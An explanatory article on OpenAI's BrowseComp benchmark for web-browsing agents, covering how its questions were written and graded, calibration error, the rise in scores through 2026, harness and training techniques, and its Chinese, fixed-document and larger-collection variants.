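# BrowseComp: OpenAI's test of whether web-browsing agents can find obscure facts

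## How the questions were written and how answers are graded

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025 to test whether AI systems can find obscure facts on the web. Each question has one short answer, such as the name of a person or place, that is hard to find but easy to check. Jason Wei and nine colleagues at OpenAI wrote the paper that introduced the test. The name stands for "Browsing Competition", according to *BrowseComp*, the manual for a ready-to-run version in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's public library of evaluations.

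BrowseComp tests browsing agents, which are language models that can search the web and read pages over many steps before answering. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". A browsing agent is independent mostly in that it chooses its next query after reading the results of the last one. Deep-research agents, such as OpenAI's Deep Research, are browsing agents built for long investigations, often with dozens or hundreds of searches per question.

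OpenAI already had a test of short factual questions, SimpleQA. *Introducing SimpleQA* presented it as a harder successor to TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019), on which models had little room left to improve. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, scored below 40% on SimpleQA from memory. In March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 88% for a smaller, cheaper version. With scores that close, the test no longer separates good searchers from mediocre ones. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* quotes OpenAI as calling SimpleQA "saturated" for models with fast browsing tools, and says the new questions may take tens or even hundreds of websites to answer. OpenAI likened BrowseComp to a programming contest, which measures only one useful part of a programmer's job.

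### From a known fact to a hard question

Human writers, whom OpenAI calls trainers, wrote all the questions by working backwards from the answers. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes the steps. The writer picks a person, place or thing, selects several properties that together fit nothing else, and asks for whatever has all of them. Each property alone may fit thousands of candidates. The answer also had to be indisputable and unlikely to change over time, since OpenAI meant to grade against a fixed key.

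A draft question then had to pass difficulty checks. GPT-4o (with and without browsing), an early version of Deep Research, and o1 (an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering) all had to fail on it. The writer also ran five Google searches and confirmed that the answer did not appear on the first page of results. Finally, the question was meant to be hard enough that another person could not solve it within ten minutes.

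Accounts differ on how strictly OpenAI enforced that last rule. The appendix of *LakeQA* (2026), a later question-answering benchmark, says that writers added criteria whenever a second person found the answer within ten minutes. InfoQ describes the ten minutes only as a goal for writers. It seems safest to read the figure as the intended difficulty, not as a measured minimum for every question.

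Writers chose topics they knew and liked, so the mix of subjects reflects their interests more than any plan. The subjects include entertainment, sports, science, history, politics and geography. According to *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, a Weights & Biases report from the week of the release, OpenAI discarded 21 of the original 1,287 questions because their reference answers were ambiguous or wrong, leaving 1,266.

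The questions are long for trivia, averaging about 129 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a count by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *EvoBrowseComp*. They also turned each question into a graph, with the people, things and attributes it mentions as nodes and the logical links between them as edges. BrowseComp questions averaged nearly nine nodes. DeepSearchQA, a newer set of search questions, averaged 65 tokens and fewer than six nodes.

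OpenAI published only the questions and answers. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrowseComp-Plus* that the dataset leaves out the web pages that support each answer, so nobody can look up how the question's writer got from the clues to the answer. OpenAI encrypted the file and added a marker string so that developers can filter the questions out of training data. It also asked people not to post examples publicly.

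### How people did, and why checking is so much easier than finding

OpenAI had its trainers attempt questions that others had written, with a limit of two hours per question. Lee (2025), in *BrowseComp*, a set of notes on the original paper, reports that the trainers offered solutions to 367 of 1,255 questions (29.2%), and that 317 of those solutions (86.4%) matched the reference answer. About a quarter of all attempts therefore produced the reference answer. Some of the 50 mismatches may be human errors and others may be second valid answers, which matters when judging a reported score.

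A later group of searchers did about as well. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduced a benchmark built on recent news and records, recruited people to work on BrowseComp questions using only web search and required them to spend at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30%. The similar results from two separate groups are decent evidence that the questions are as hard as OpenAI described, though both groups would presumably have solved more with more time.

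The difficulty lies in finding the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a question asks for a film whose director trained as a dentist, whose composer died before the premiere and whose first screening took place in a port town. If 5,000 films fit the period and country, and each clue takes one minute to check, checking every film against all three clues would take 250 hours. Someone who already has the right title could confirm it in three minutes.

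A searcher could cut the 250 hours by dropping each film at its first failed clue. If each check rules out nine films in ten, the searcher makes 5,000 first checks, 500 second checks and 50 third checks, which takes about 92 hours. Finding a short list saves much more time. If a web page lists forty films by former dentists, the search takes two hours at most. Much of the skill that BrowseComp rewards is therefore in guessing which clue leads to a short list, and the five-search check is meant to remove questions where the first guess is enough.

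OpenAI ran Deep Research on each question 64 times, and Lee reports that it never solved 14% of the questions and always solved 16%. OpenAI then gave it the answers to the questions it had never solved and asked for supporting evidence, which it found in most cases, so its failures came mainly from not finding the answer. Lee asks how OpenAI decided that the evidence was good enough, which is a fair question because an agent that has been given the answer may settle for a weak match.

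### How a grader model marks an answer

Every agent must finish with an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A grader model, meaning a second language model that does the marking, then receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese-language counterpart of the test, reprint OpenAI's instructions to the grader, which OpenAI had adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They ask for four things:

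1. Copy out the final answer from the response, or write "None" if the response gives no definite one.
2. Explain whether it differs in any meaningful way from the reference answer. The grader must not try to solve the question or argue for some other answer.
3. Mark it correct or incorrect.
4. Copy out the stated confidence, and put 100 if the agent gave none.

Numerical answers may differ from the reference by a small margin of error. The instructions do not specify how small, so the grader has to decide whether 1,190 metres is close enough to 1,200. There is no partial credit, and ambiguity counts against the agent, so a response that hedges between two names should fail even when one of them is right.

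These rules simplify grading, since comparing two short strings is far easier than judging an essay, and different graders should mostly agree. But the score depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess with a poor explanation scores the same as a carefully sourced finding. An agent that finds a valid answer other than the reference answer gets no credit.

OpenAI's wording does not require a particular grader. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1. In the Inspect Evals version, the model being tested grades its own answers unless the user names another grader. Browsing is also off by default, so the model has to answer from memory. Anyone running this version should change both settings.

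### Calibration error

The stated confidence feeds a second measure, calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident an agent claims to be and how often it is right. Zhou and colleagues sort answers into five bins by confidence (below 20%, from 20% to below 40%, and so on) and compute

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(i) - \text{conf}(i)\bigr|$$

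Here *B* is the number of bins, *N* the total number of answers and *n<sub>i</sub>* the number in bin *i*. In that bin, acc(*i*) is the share of correct answers and conf(*i*) is the average confidence.

An agent answering 100 questions might state 90% confidence on 60 of them and get half right, a gap of 40 points. On the other 40, it might state 30% confidence and get 20% right, a gap of 10 points. Its calibration error would be 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. If the agent had got 40% of the second bin right, it would have been underconfident there by 10 points, and the error would still be 28.

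If an agent doesn't state its confidence in an answer, the grader records it as 100%, which makes the agent look overconfident if the answer is wrong.

### The results at launch

The launch scores below come from Inspect Evals, except those for Deep Research, which come from Lee. The columns on search and reasoning follow *DeepDive* (2025), a paper on training open search agents.

| System | Searches the web | Reasons at length | Accuracy | Calibration error |
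|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | no | 0.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | yes | no | 1.9% | 82% |
| o1 | no | yes | 9.9% | 65% |
| Deep Research | yes | yes | 51.5% | 91% |

OpenAI also tested GPT-4.5, a larger model without browsing, which scored close to zero. *DeepDive* lists GPT-4o at 0.9% instead of 0.6%, a difference of about four questions.

Giving GPT-4o a search tool added only 1.3 points, which makes sense because the question writers had made sure that a handful of obvious searches would not work. The o1 model gained far more from reasoning without web access, presumably by recalling candidate answers and testing them against the clues from memory. If the gains from search and reasoning were additive, a system with both would score around 11%. Deep Research, which has both, scored 51.5%. This suggests that each ability makes the other more useful, since reasoning leads to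 better queries and search provides more information to reason about.

That reading is plausible, but the launch results can't confirm it because they don't include o1 with browsing, which would have shown what search alone adds to a reasoning model. Besides giving Deep Research web access, OpenAI had trained it specifically for tasks of this kind, and Allabadi and colleagues note that it also used a great deal of computation per question. Lee therefore treats its 51.5% score as closer to an upper bound than to a fair point of comparison for other models.

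The difficulty checks also skew the table. Writers kept only questions that GPT-4o, o1 and an early Deep Research had failed, so those models' low scores are partly a result of the selection. Models from other companies weren't used in the checks, which gives them a slight advantage. The checks evidently didn't remove every question the tested models could answer, since o1 later answered about 125 of them. A model that fails a question once may still answer it on another attempt.

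The calibration figures are more doubtful than the accuracies. Weights & Biases takes them as a sign that models with browsing rely too readily on what they retrieve, and the rise from 69% to 82% for GPT-4o supports that reading. But the 91% for Deep Research is hard to reconcile with the formula above. An agent that was right 51.5% of the time and always claimed total certainty would have a calibration error of 48.5%. To reach 91%, it would have to be confident mainly when wrong and doubtful mainly when right. Yet Weights & Biases also reports that combining many attempts per question raised accuracy by up to 25%, and that the best method was best-of-N, which here means keeping the most confident answer. That method could hardly work if the agent were more confident in its wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues measured a calibration error of just 9% for the same product on their Chinese questions.

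The most likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated calibration error differently. Inspect Evals notes that the original paper gives no formula. In its own reruns, GPT-4o scored 0.9% on the full set and o1 scored 10% on the first 100 questions, both close to OpenAI's accuracy figures. But their calibration errors were 56% and 48%, well below the published 69% and 65%. The GPT-4o run cost about $20 at May 2025 prices, and Inspect Evals estimated that a full o1 run would cost $350 to $400.

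## How scores rose from 2% to above 90%

In April 2025, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of BrowseComp's questions correctly, and Deep Research answered 51.5%. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 90.1%. The best scores since then have been only about three points higher.

The table below lists some of the main results. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*. The Kimi K3 score comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch page of a Chinese model that anyone can download. R&D World (2026) reprints Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos 5. The rest come second-hand from two leaderboards that record how each company ran the test: LLM Reference for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Steel.dev for the others.

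| Date | System | Score | Run settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9% | thinking mode |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | with tools |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | not stated |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | search, browsing and Python |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | "xhigh" reasoning effort |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | one agent, maximum effort, up to 10 million tokens |
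| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | several agents |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | one agent |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | four agents in parallel |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | maximum effort, earlier steps condensed at 300,000 tokens |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | best result at any effort setting |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | maximum effort, earlier steps condensed at 200,000 tokens, up to 500 steps |

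The top 25 on LLM Reference, which has entries up to 20 November 2026, has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. It also omits GPT-6 Astra, so a missing model may still have a published score elsewhere.

Each score measures a model together with its harness, the software that sets the model's tools, prompts, limits and memory handling. A team can therefore raise its score without changing the model.

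### Longer searches

The simplest change is to let the agent search for longer. Some teams cap the number of steps, each roughly one search or one page opened. NVIDIA allowed its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model 400 steps, and the Chinese company Meituan allowed LongCat-2.5 1,024 rounds. Anthropic caps tokens instead, at 10 million for its recent models. A question that used all 10 million at Claude Opus 5's input price of $5 per million would cost $50 before any discount for reused text. Most questions presumably need far less. Exa, a search company, reports 74.0% on the full test at about $0.50 per question, or roughly $630 for one run.

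Extra time only helps a model that can use it. According to Steel.dev, Moonshot's own model card lists scores of 60.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 7.4% for an earlier K2 model. Moonshot built K2 Thinking to reason between tool calls and to continue for hundreds of steps, as BrowseComp questions require.

Bigger budgets explain only part of the rise, because better models also use their budgets more efficiently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview outscored Claude Opus 4.6 with about a fifth of the tokens. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, scored 83.3%, close to the older GPT-5.5's 84.4%, at less than half the cost by OpenAI's estimate.

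### Repeated attempts and votes

A team can also run the agent several times on the same question and choose among the answers. This works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so an answer that recurs is more likely to be right.

An agent that attempts a question several times can choose its final answer by majority vote, by confidence-weighted vote, or by best-of-N, which keeps the single most confident answer. Suppose it makes eight attempts. Two give the correct name, with stated confidences of 85% and 80%. Three give the same wrong name, at 30%, 25% and 20%. The other three each give a different wrong name, at 40%, 35% and 20%. A majority vote picks the wrong name, by three votes to two. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidences behind each name, so the correct name wins by 165 to 75. Best-of-N also picks the correct name here. But if one of the last three answers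 had come with 95% confidence, best-of-N would have picked it, while the weighted vote would still have chosen correctly.

Choosing among an agent's attempts at a question can't help if none of them found the correct answer. OpenAI ran Deep Research 64 times on each question, and it failed every time on 14% of them, so choosing among those attempts could yield a score of at most 86%.

In a related method, the model follows several lines of reasoning at once and combines them before it answers. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 does this in its "Heavy Thinking" mode, which raised its score from 56.6% to 73.1% without changing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

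### Context management

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If an average web page takes 8,000 tokens, a window of 256,000 tokens holds 32 pages, but a hard question may need hundreds. Context management lets the search continue by summarizing or discarding earlier steps.

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report from Moonshot, gives scores for several models with and without it. The table adds GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, using data from Steel.dev, and Kimi K3, using data from Moonshot AI.

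| Model | Without context management | With context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The first four models gain between 14 and 21 points, more than many new models add over their predecessors. Kimi K3 gains 0.8 points, or about ten questions. K3 has a context window of a million tokens, four times the length Moonshot used for K2.5, so most of its searches probably fit without trimming. K3 also had far fewer wrong answers left to fix.

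Scores also depend on how the agent manages its context. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0% with simple context folding, which trims older material and keeps the rest. It scored 78.6% with discard-all, which deletes the whole search record when it gets too long and has the agent start again from the question.

An agent does better after losing all its notes, probably because a fresh start also clears away its mistakes. An agent that has used 200,000 tokens investigating the wrong country will probably carry that assumption into its summary, whereas a restarted agent may begin from another clue. Discard-all is therefore close to making repeated attempts, except that the agent stops at the first answer it accepts.

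How much extra windows could help depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If an agent has a 40% chance of answering each question within one window, five windows would give it a 92% chance. If the chance is instead 75% on half the questions and 5% on the other half, one window still gives 40% overall, but five give only about 61%, because the agent would still answer only about 23% of the harder half.

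Discard-all also depends on good checking, because an agent that settles on a wrong answer in its first context window never gets a second try. Meituan's harness for LongCat-2.5 adds a verification step. It scored 91.9% in November 2026 with just two tools, one for searching and one for reading pages.

### Several agents at once

In a multi-agent run, a coordinating agent breaks the question into subtasks and hands them to subagents, which search at the same time. For the invented film question in the previous section, one subagent could look for directors who trained as dentists and another for composers who died before a premiere. Each subagent has its own context window and returns only its findings, so this setup is also a form of context management.

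| System | One agent | Several agents | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 12% |

Every system in the table improved, but by very different amounts, and the companies' setups differ too much to say why. Agentpedia, a site for developers, reports that Anthropic tried several arrangements and got its best score from asynchronous subagents. The biggest time savings came on questions that earlier Claude models had found hard.

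The extra agents cost money. OpenAI describes its four-agent setting as using more tokens to get better and faster results. In its charts, OpenAI counts the tokens of all the agents but only the coordinating agent's time, which is reasonable because a user waits only for the coordinator to finish.

Comparing single-agent scores with multi-agent scores is misleading. In July 2026 OpenAI called the 92.2% scored by its four-agent system a new state of the art, but its table of rivals listed Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0%, which was that model's score with one agent. Anthropic's system card, the technical document released with the model, had already reported 93.3% for Mythos 5 with multiple agents, in a separate section. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Mythos 5 when each used one agent, but Mythos 5 scored higher when each used several.

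Coordinating is a skill that a model can learn. The Kimi Team trained K2.5's coordinator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The subagents stayed fixed, because a right or wrong final answer does not reveal which subagent deserves the credit or the blame. The reward had three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

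The last term, *r*<sub>perf</sub>, scores the final result. The first term rewards the coordinator for creating subagents, since otherwise it tended to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> shrink to zero during training, leaving only *r*<sub>perf</sub>.

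The team also limited the length of a run in "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent at each stage:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Bigr)$$

Here *S*<sub>main</sub> is the number of steps the coordinator takes in stage *t*, and *S*<sub>sub,*i*</sub> is the number taken by subagent *i*. If the coordinator spends one step launching three subagents that take 20, 30 and 35 steps, the stage counts as 36 critical steps (one plus the longest subagent's 35), although the agents took 86 in total. Adding a fourth subagent with a ten-step task would not change the count. The coordinator can shorten the stage only by splitting up the longest task. On tasks that involve collecting many items, K2.5's agents finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

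### Training on synthetic questions

Most makers of closed models publish little about how they train them to search. Developers of open agents have been more forthcoming, and many rely on synthetic questions, which software generates in the style of BrowseComp. A common recipe has six steps:

1. Link facts into a chain. The software might start at the page of a mountain observatory, follow a link to the astronomer who ran it, then to the ship on which she emigrated, and then to the shipyard that built it.
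2. Hide the names and dates. The observatory becomes "a research station above 2,000 metres", and 1928 becomes "between the wars". The question asks for the shipyard.
3. Keep only questions with one short answer, and drop any that a model can answer from memory or with a quick search.
4. Have a strong agent attempt each question, and save the searches that end in the right answer.
5. Fine-tune a smaller model on those searches, so that it learns to imitate them step by step.
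6. Apply reinforcement learning. The model now runs its own searches and earns a reward when its answer matches the reference.

The second step adds the most difficulty because it removes the words a search engine could match. But if the description becomes too vague, a second shipyard may also fit it, and training would then penalize the model for a valid answer.

WebSailor, a family of open agents that Alibaba researchers released in 2025, is an early example of the approach. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant Reasoning on BrowseComp*, another leaderboard, lists its 32-billion-parameter version at 10.5% and its 72-billion-parameter version at 12%. (Parameters are another name for weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) More than doubling the size added just 1.5 points. By November 2025, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch had reached 43.4% with 30 billion parameters, according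 to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*.

Agents-A1, a research agent from June 2026, gives a rough idea of how much the later steps contribute. Its developers started from Qwen3.5-35B, which scores 61.0% as released. The model scored 74.6% after fine-tuning, and the final version scored 75.5%. Fine-tuning seems to account for nearly all of the gain, though the agent's harness may also have helped, since it uses a second model to summarize web pages.

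### Training in a simulated web

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of searches because the model attempts each question repeatedly and may search hundreds of times per attempt. Searching the live web costs money and takes time, and search providers limit how many searches a customer can make. Past a certain point, adding processors therefore no longer speeds up training.

Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2* (2026), avoided most of this by building a small copy of the web. They began with a collection of documents and as few as 100 starting points, such as names or user queries. An agent explored the collection from each starting point and wrote a question and a way to check the answer. The software then predicted what a searching agent would probably look up, fetched the matching pages from the real web once, and stored them. All later training searches used the stored pages.

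| | Live web | Simulated web |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searches | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Waiting time per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The untrained model scored 27.5% on the same measure, an average over the team's test tasks. Training in the simulation worked at least as well as training on the real web, at under 1% of the search cost. Earlier researchers had found that agents trained on stored pages did worse once they faced live search. Chen, Faria and colleagues found that their success depended on the pages they had fetched, since training on the same questions with a fixed collection such as Wikipedia gave worse results. Using a weaker search tool during training also produced a better agent, apparently because the agent learned to keep trying.

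The resulting model has only 4 billion parameters and scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, seven points below the original Deep Research. Its developers skipped the fourth and fifth steps of the recipe above and used reinforcement learning alone, without having the model imitate a stronger agent. The result complicates the lesson from Agents-A1, because reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model substantially when it has not already learned from good examples.

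### How far small models have come

AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, scored 84.0% in September 2026. That is eight times the score of the slightly larger WebSailor-32B and close to the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released four or five months earlier. Anyone can download the model and the software used to test it.

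Some of the increase came from the harness. Steel.dev lists a limit of 300 turns for each inner search and 1,500 overall, enough for five full-length searches per question. The agent gets no feedback on whether an answer is correct and has to rely on its own confidence, which keeps the procedure fair but makes it slow. A small model that needs 1,500 turns may not be much cheaper to run than a large one that needs 100.

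Small models can also run on modest hardware, with some loss of accuracy. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with 74 billion parameters, scored 70.0% at full precision. A compressed version that takes up about 24 gigabytes, roughly the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card, scored 66.75%.

Part of AREX-2's progress came from its base model, Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model of the same size, had already scored 61.0% in February 2026 without AREX-2's training. Running the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B in the same harness would show how much that training added.

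## Versions in other languages, with fixed documents and with images

The original BrowseComp questions are in English, depend on a web that keeps changing, and require no images. Other teams have built versions that alter one of these conditions. Their scores can't be compared directly with the original's because the questions, documents or tools differ.

### BrowseComp-ZH: questions from the Chinese web

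Zhou and colleagues released BrowseComp-ZH in April 2025, the same month as the original. They wrote new questions in Chinese because translating the English ones would have changed what the test measures. A clue that leads an English searcher to Wikipedia or the film database IMDb may lead to no equivalent page in Chinese. Other clues become easy keyword searches once translated, or read so unnaturally that they don't work as searches. The Chinese web is also hard to search because useful facts are scattered across encyclopaedias, question-and-answer sites and government portals, different sites use different names for the same thing, and search engines index many specialized pages poorly.

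Ten writers with master's or doctoral degrees wrote questions by working backwards from known answers, as OpenAI's writers had. They tried three sets of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised any question whose answer appeared on a first page of results. They also revised questions that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek could easily answer with web search. Unlike OpenAI, they recorded at least one supporting web page for each question.

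This produced 480 questions. The writers then spent up to ten minutes on one another's questions, using only search engines, and removed the 76 they could solve. For the remaining 404, the team collected answers from several AI systems and checked whether any answer other than the reference also fitted every clue. They dropped 115 questions, more than a quarter, as ambiguous, leaving 289. This suggests that the original BrowseComp, from which OpenAI removed only 21 questions, may still contain some ambiguous ones.

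| System | Web searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | repeated | 42.9% |
| o1 | none | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 27.3% |
| Doubao (Deep Search) | repeated | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 23.2% |
| Perplexity (Research) | repeated | 22.6% |
| Yuanbao | one round | 12.2% |
| Kimi (Deep Think) | one round | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek (Deep Think) | one round | 7.6% |

Models can answer a much larger share of BrowseComp-ZH questions from memory than of the original questions, on which o1 scored 9.9%. Anyone reporting a BrowseComp-ZH score should therefore also run the model without web access to show how much searching added.

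The oddest result is DeepSeek's fall from 23.2% to 7.6% with search turned on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model relied on unreliable search results over its own, more accurate knowledge. They may be right, but the two scores come from different systems. The higher one comes from the R1 model answering directly, and the lower one from DeepSeek's consumer search product, which performs a single round of retrieval. Kimi and Yuanbao had the same limit and also did badly. One round rarely answers a question with several obscure clues, so the model probably had to choose among results that matched only some of them. Testing R1 with repeated searches would have shown whether the model or the product caused the drop.

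BrowseComp-ZH is the right version for testing an agent that will search Chinese sites. It has 289 questions, so a score near 43% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and small differences between agents could be due to chance. The scores above come from early 2025 models, so a team testing a current agent needs a more recent baseline.

### BrowseComp-Plus: a fixed set of documents

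Two teams can test the same model on the live web and get different scores because they use different search engines or run the test months apart. Search companies also don't reveal how they rank pages, and they charge for queries. Chen and colleagues addressed these problems in August 2025 with BrowseComp-Plus, which keeps many of OpenAI's questions but replaces the web with 100,195 documents that anyone can download.

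BrowseComp-Plus first had to reconstruct the evidence that OpenAI had left out. It gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with web search, and asked for pages supporting each clue.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's full set | 1,266 |
| o3 returned usable evidence | 1,142 |
| The team downloaded every page that o3 cited | 1,005 |
| Human checkers confirmed that the documents support the whole answer | 830 |

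Fourteen students spent over 400 hours on the checking. They marked the passage that supported each clue, and if support for a clue was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. To add misleading near-matches, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and saved up to 100 Google results for each search. The average question has about six documents with evidence and 76 near-matches.

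The filtering favours questions whose evidence was still online and could be found by someone who already knew the answer. That alone makes a score on these 830 questions a poor estimate of a score on all 1,266, and the search space is also smaller.

### Separating finding from reasoning

With fixed documents, a tester can change only the retriever, the search component that ranks documents for a query. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a standard keyword method that gives extra weight to rare words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. They also gave two models the evidence directly, without a search.

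| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4.1 failed on 6.5% of the questions when it was given the evidence. Human checkers confirmed that the documents were sufficient, so those were failures of reasoning. When it had to search with the better retriever, it failed on 64.6%, so searching raised its failure rate by 58 points. Qwen3-32B trailed GPT-4.1 by 10 points when both had the evidence and by 25 when both had to search. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, so much of its weakness was in how it used the search tool.

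The split between finding and reasoning is only approximate. An agent must reason while searching to tell the right document from near-matches, and it skips that work when it is given only the correct documents.

Repeated searching finds much more of the evidence than a single search. When Chen and colleagues entered the whole question as a single query, the better retriever's top five results included 14.5% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found 79.0% of them with the same retriever, making about 22 searches per question. The standard setup showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each document, and letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

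With fixed documents, researchers can also remove the evidence for an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only irrelevant documents and near-matches. If an agent still gives the right answer, it probably already knew it or guessed.

### Results from 2026

The strongest agents now have little room to improve on BrowseComp-Plus. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in three harnesses that searched the same index. It scored 84.7% in a harness built for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, 91.5% in OpenResearcher, and 94.9% in their own harness, CORE. CORE searches long passages but shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each. The agent can ask for the surrounding text, and CORE replaces repeated snippets with short references. At 94.9%, GPT-5.4 missed only 42 questions and scored higher than GPT-4.1 did when it was given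 the evidence.

An agent can also search without a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the files with terminal commands, such as one that finds exact strings. Its score rose from 69.0% with a retriever to 80.0% without one, and the cost of the full run fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

A smaller test on 100 questions helps explain the gain. GPT-5.4 nano, a much cheaper model, scored 73% with terminal commands and 45% with the better retriever, even though the commands found only half as many of the documents containing the answer. Li and colleagues attribute the higher score to closer reading, because once the agent had found one useful document, it could pick out the exact passage and use it to plan the next search.

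Terminal commands work less well in larger collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, Sonnet's accuracy on a 100-question sample fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents it was 37.5%, and the agent made about three times as many tool calls per question as with the original collection.

### Larger collections

Chen and colleagues had tested the effect of size by adding educational web pages until the collection held 9,771,311 documents. This is about 97 times the original size, though they describe it as roughly ten times. They concluded that the larger collection did not change how the retrievers and agents compared. There is little evidence for this, because they ran only two weak agents, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, which averaged fewer than two searches per question. For Qwen3-32B, the better retriever's lead over keyword search did shrink, from 6.9 points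 to 1.7. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) uses an intermediate collection of one million documents, with 100 of the questions.

Even in a padded collection, the core documents were chosen to fit the test questions. Later versions avoid this by starting from a collection made for another purpose and keeping only the questions that its documents can be used to answer. BrowseComp-Wikipedia uses English Wikipedia, and another version uses ClimbMix, web text that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with CORE on both.

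| Version | Questions | Documents | Relevant documents per question | GPT-5.4 with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 | 6 | 94.9% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6.1 million | 1.7 | 51.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus on ClimbMix | 57 | 553 million | 117 | 68.4% |

GPT-5.4 did better on ClimbMix than on the Wikipedia collection, although ClimbMix is about 90 times larger, so size alone clearly doesn't determine difficulty. A likely reason is that ClimbMix contains many pages that repeat the same facts, which gives an agent many chances to find each one, whereas a fact in Wikipedia may appear in a single article. The questions also differ, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation. Anyone comparing scores on BrowseComp-Wikipedia also needs to know which collection was used. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), which introduced the test, used an index of 25.6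 million documents, about four times as many as Vuong and colleagues used.

In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) expanded the ClimbMix version to 80 questions. They broke each question into separate facts and required evidence in ClimbMix for each. AI agents then looked for rival answers, and a person reviewed the results. Only 37 questions kept their original wording, and most of the others needed rewording, an extra qualifier or the removal of a clue.

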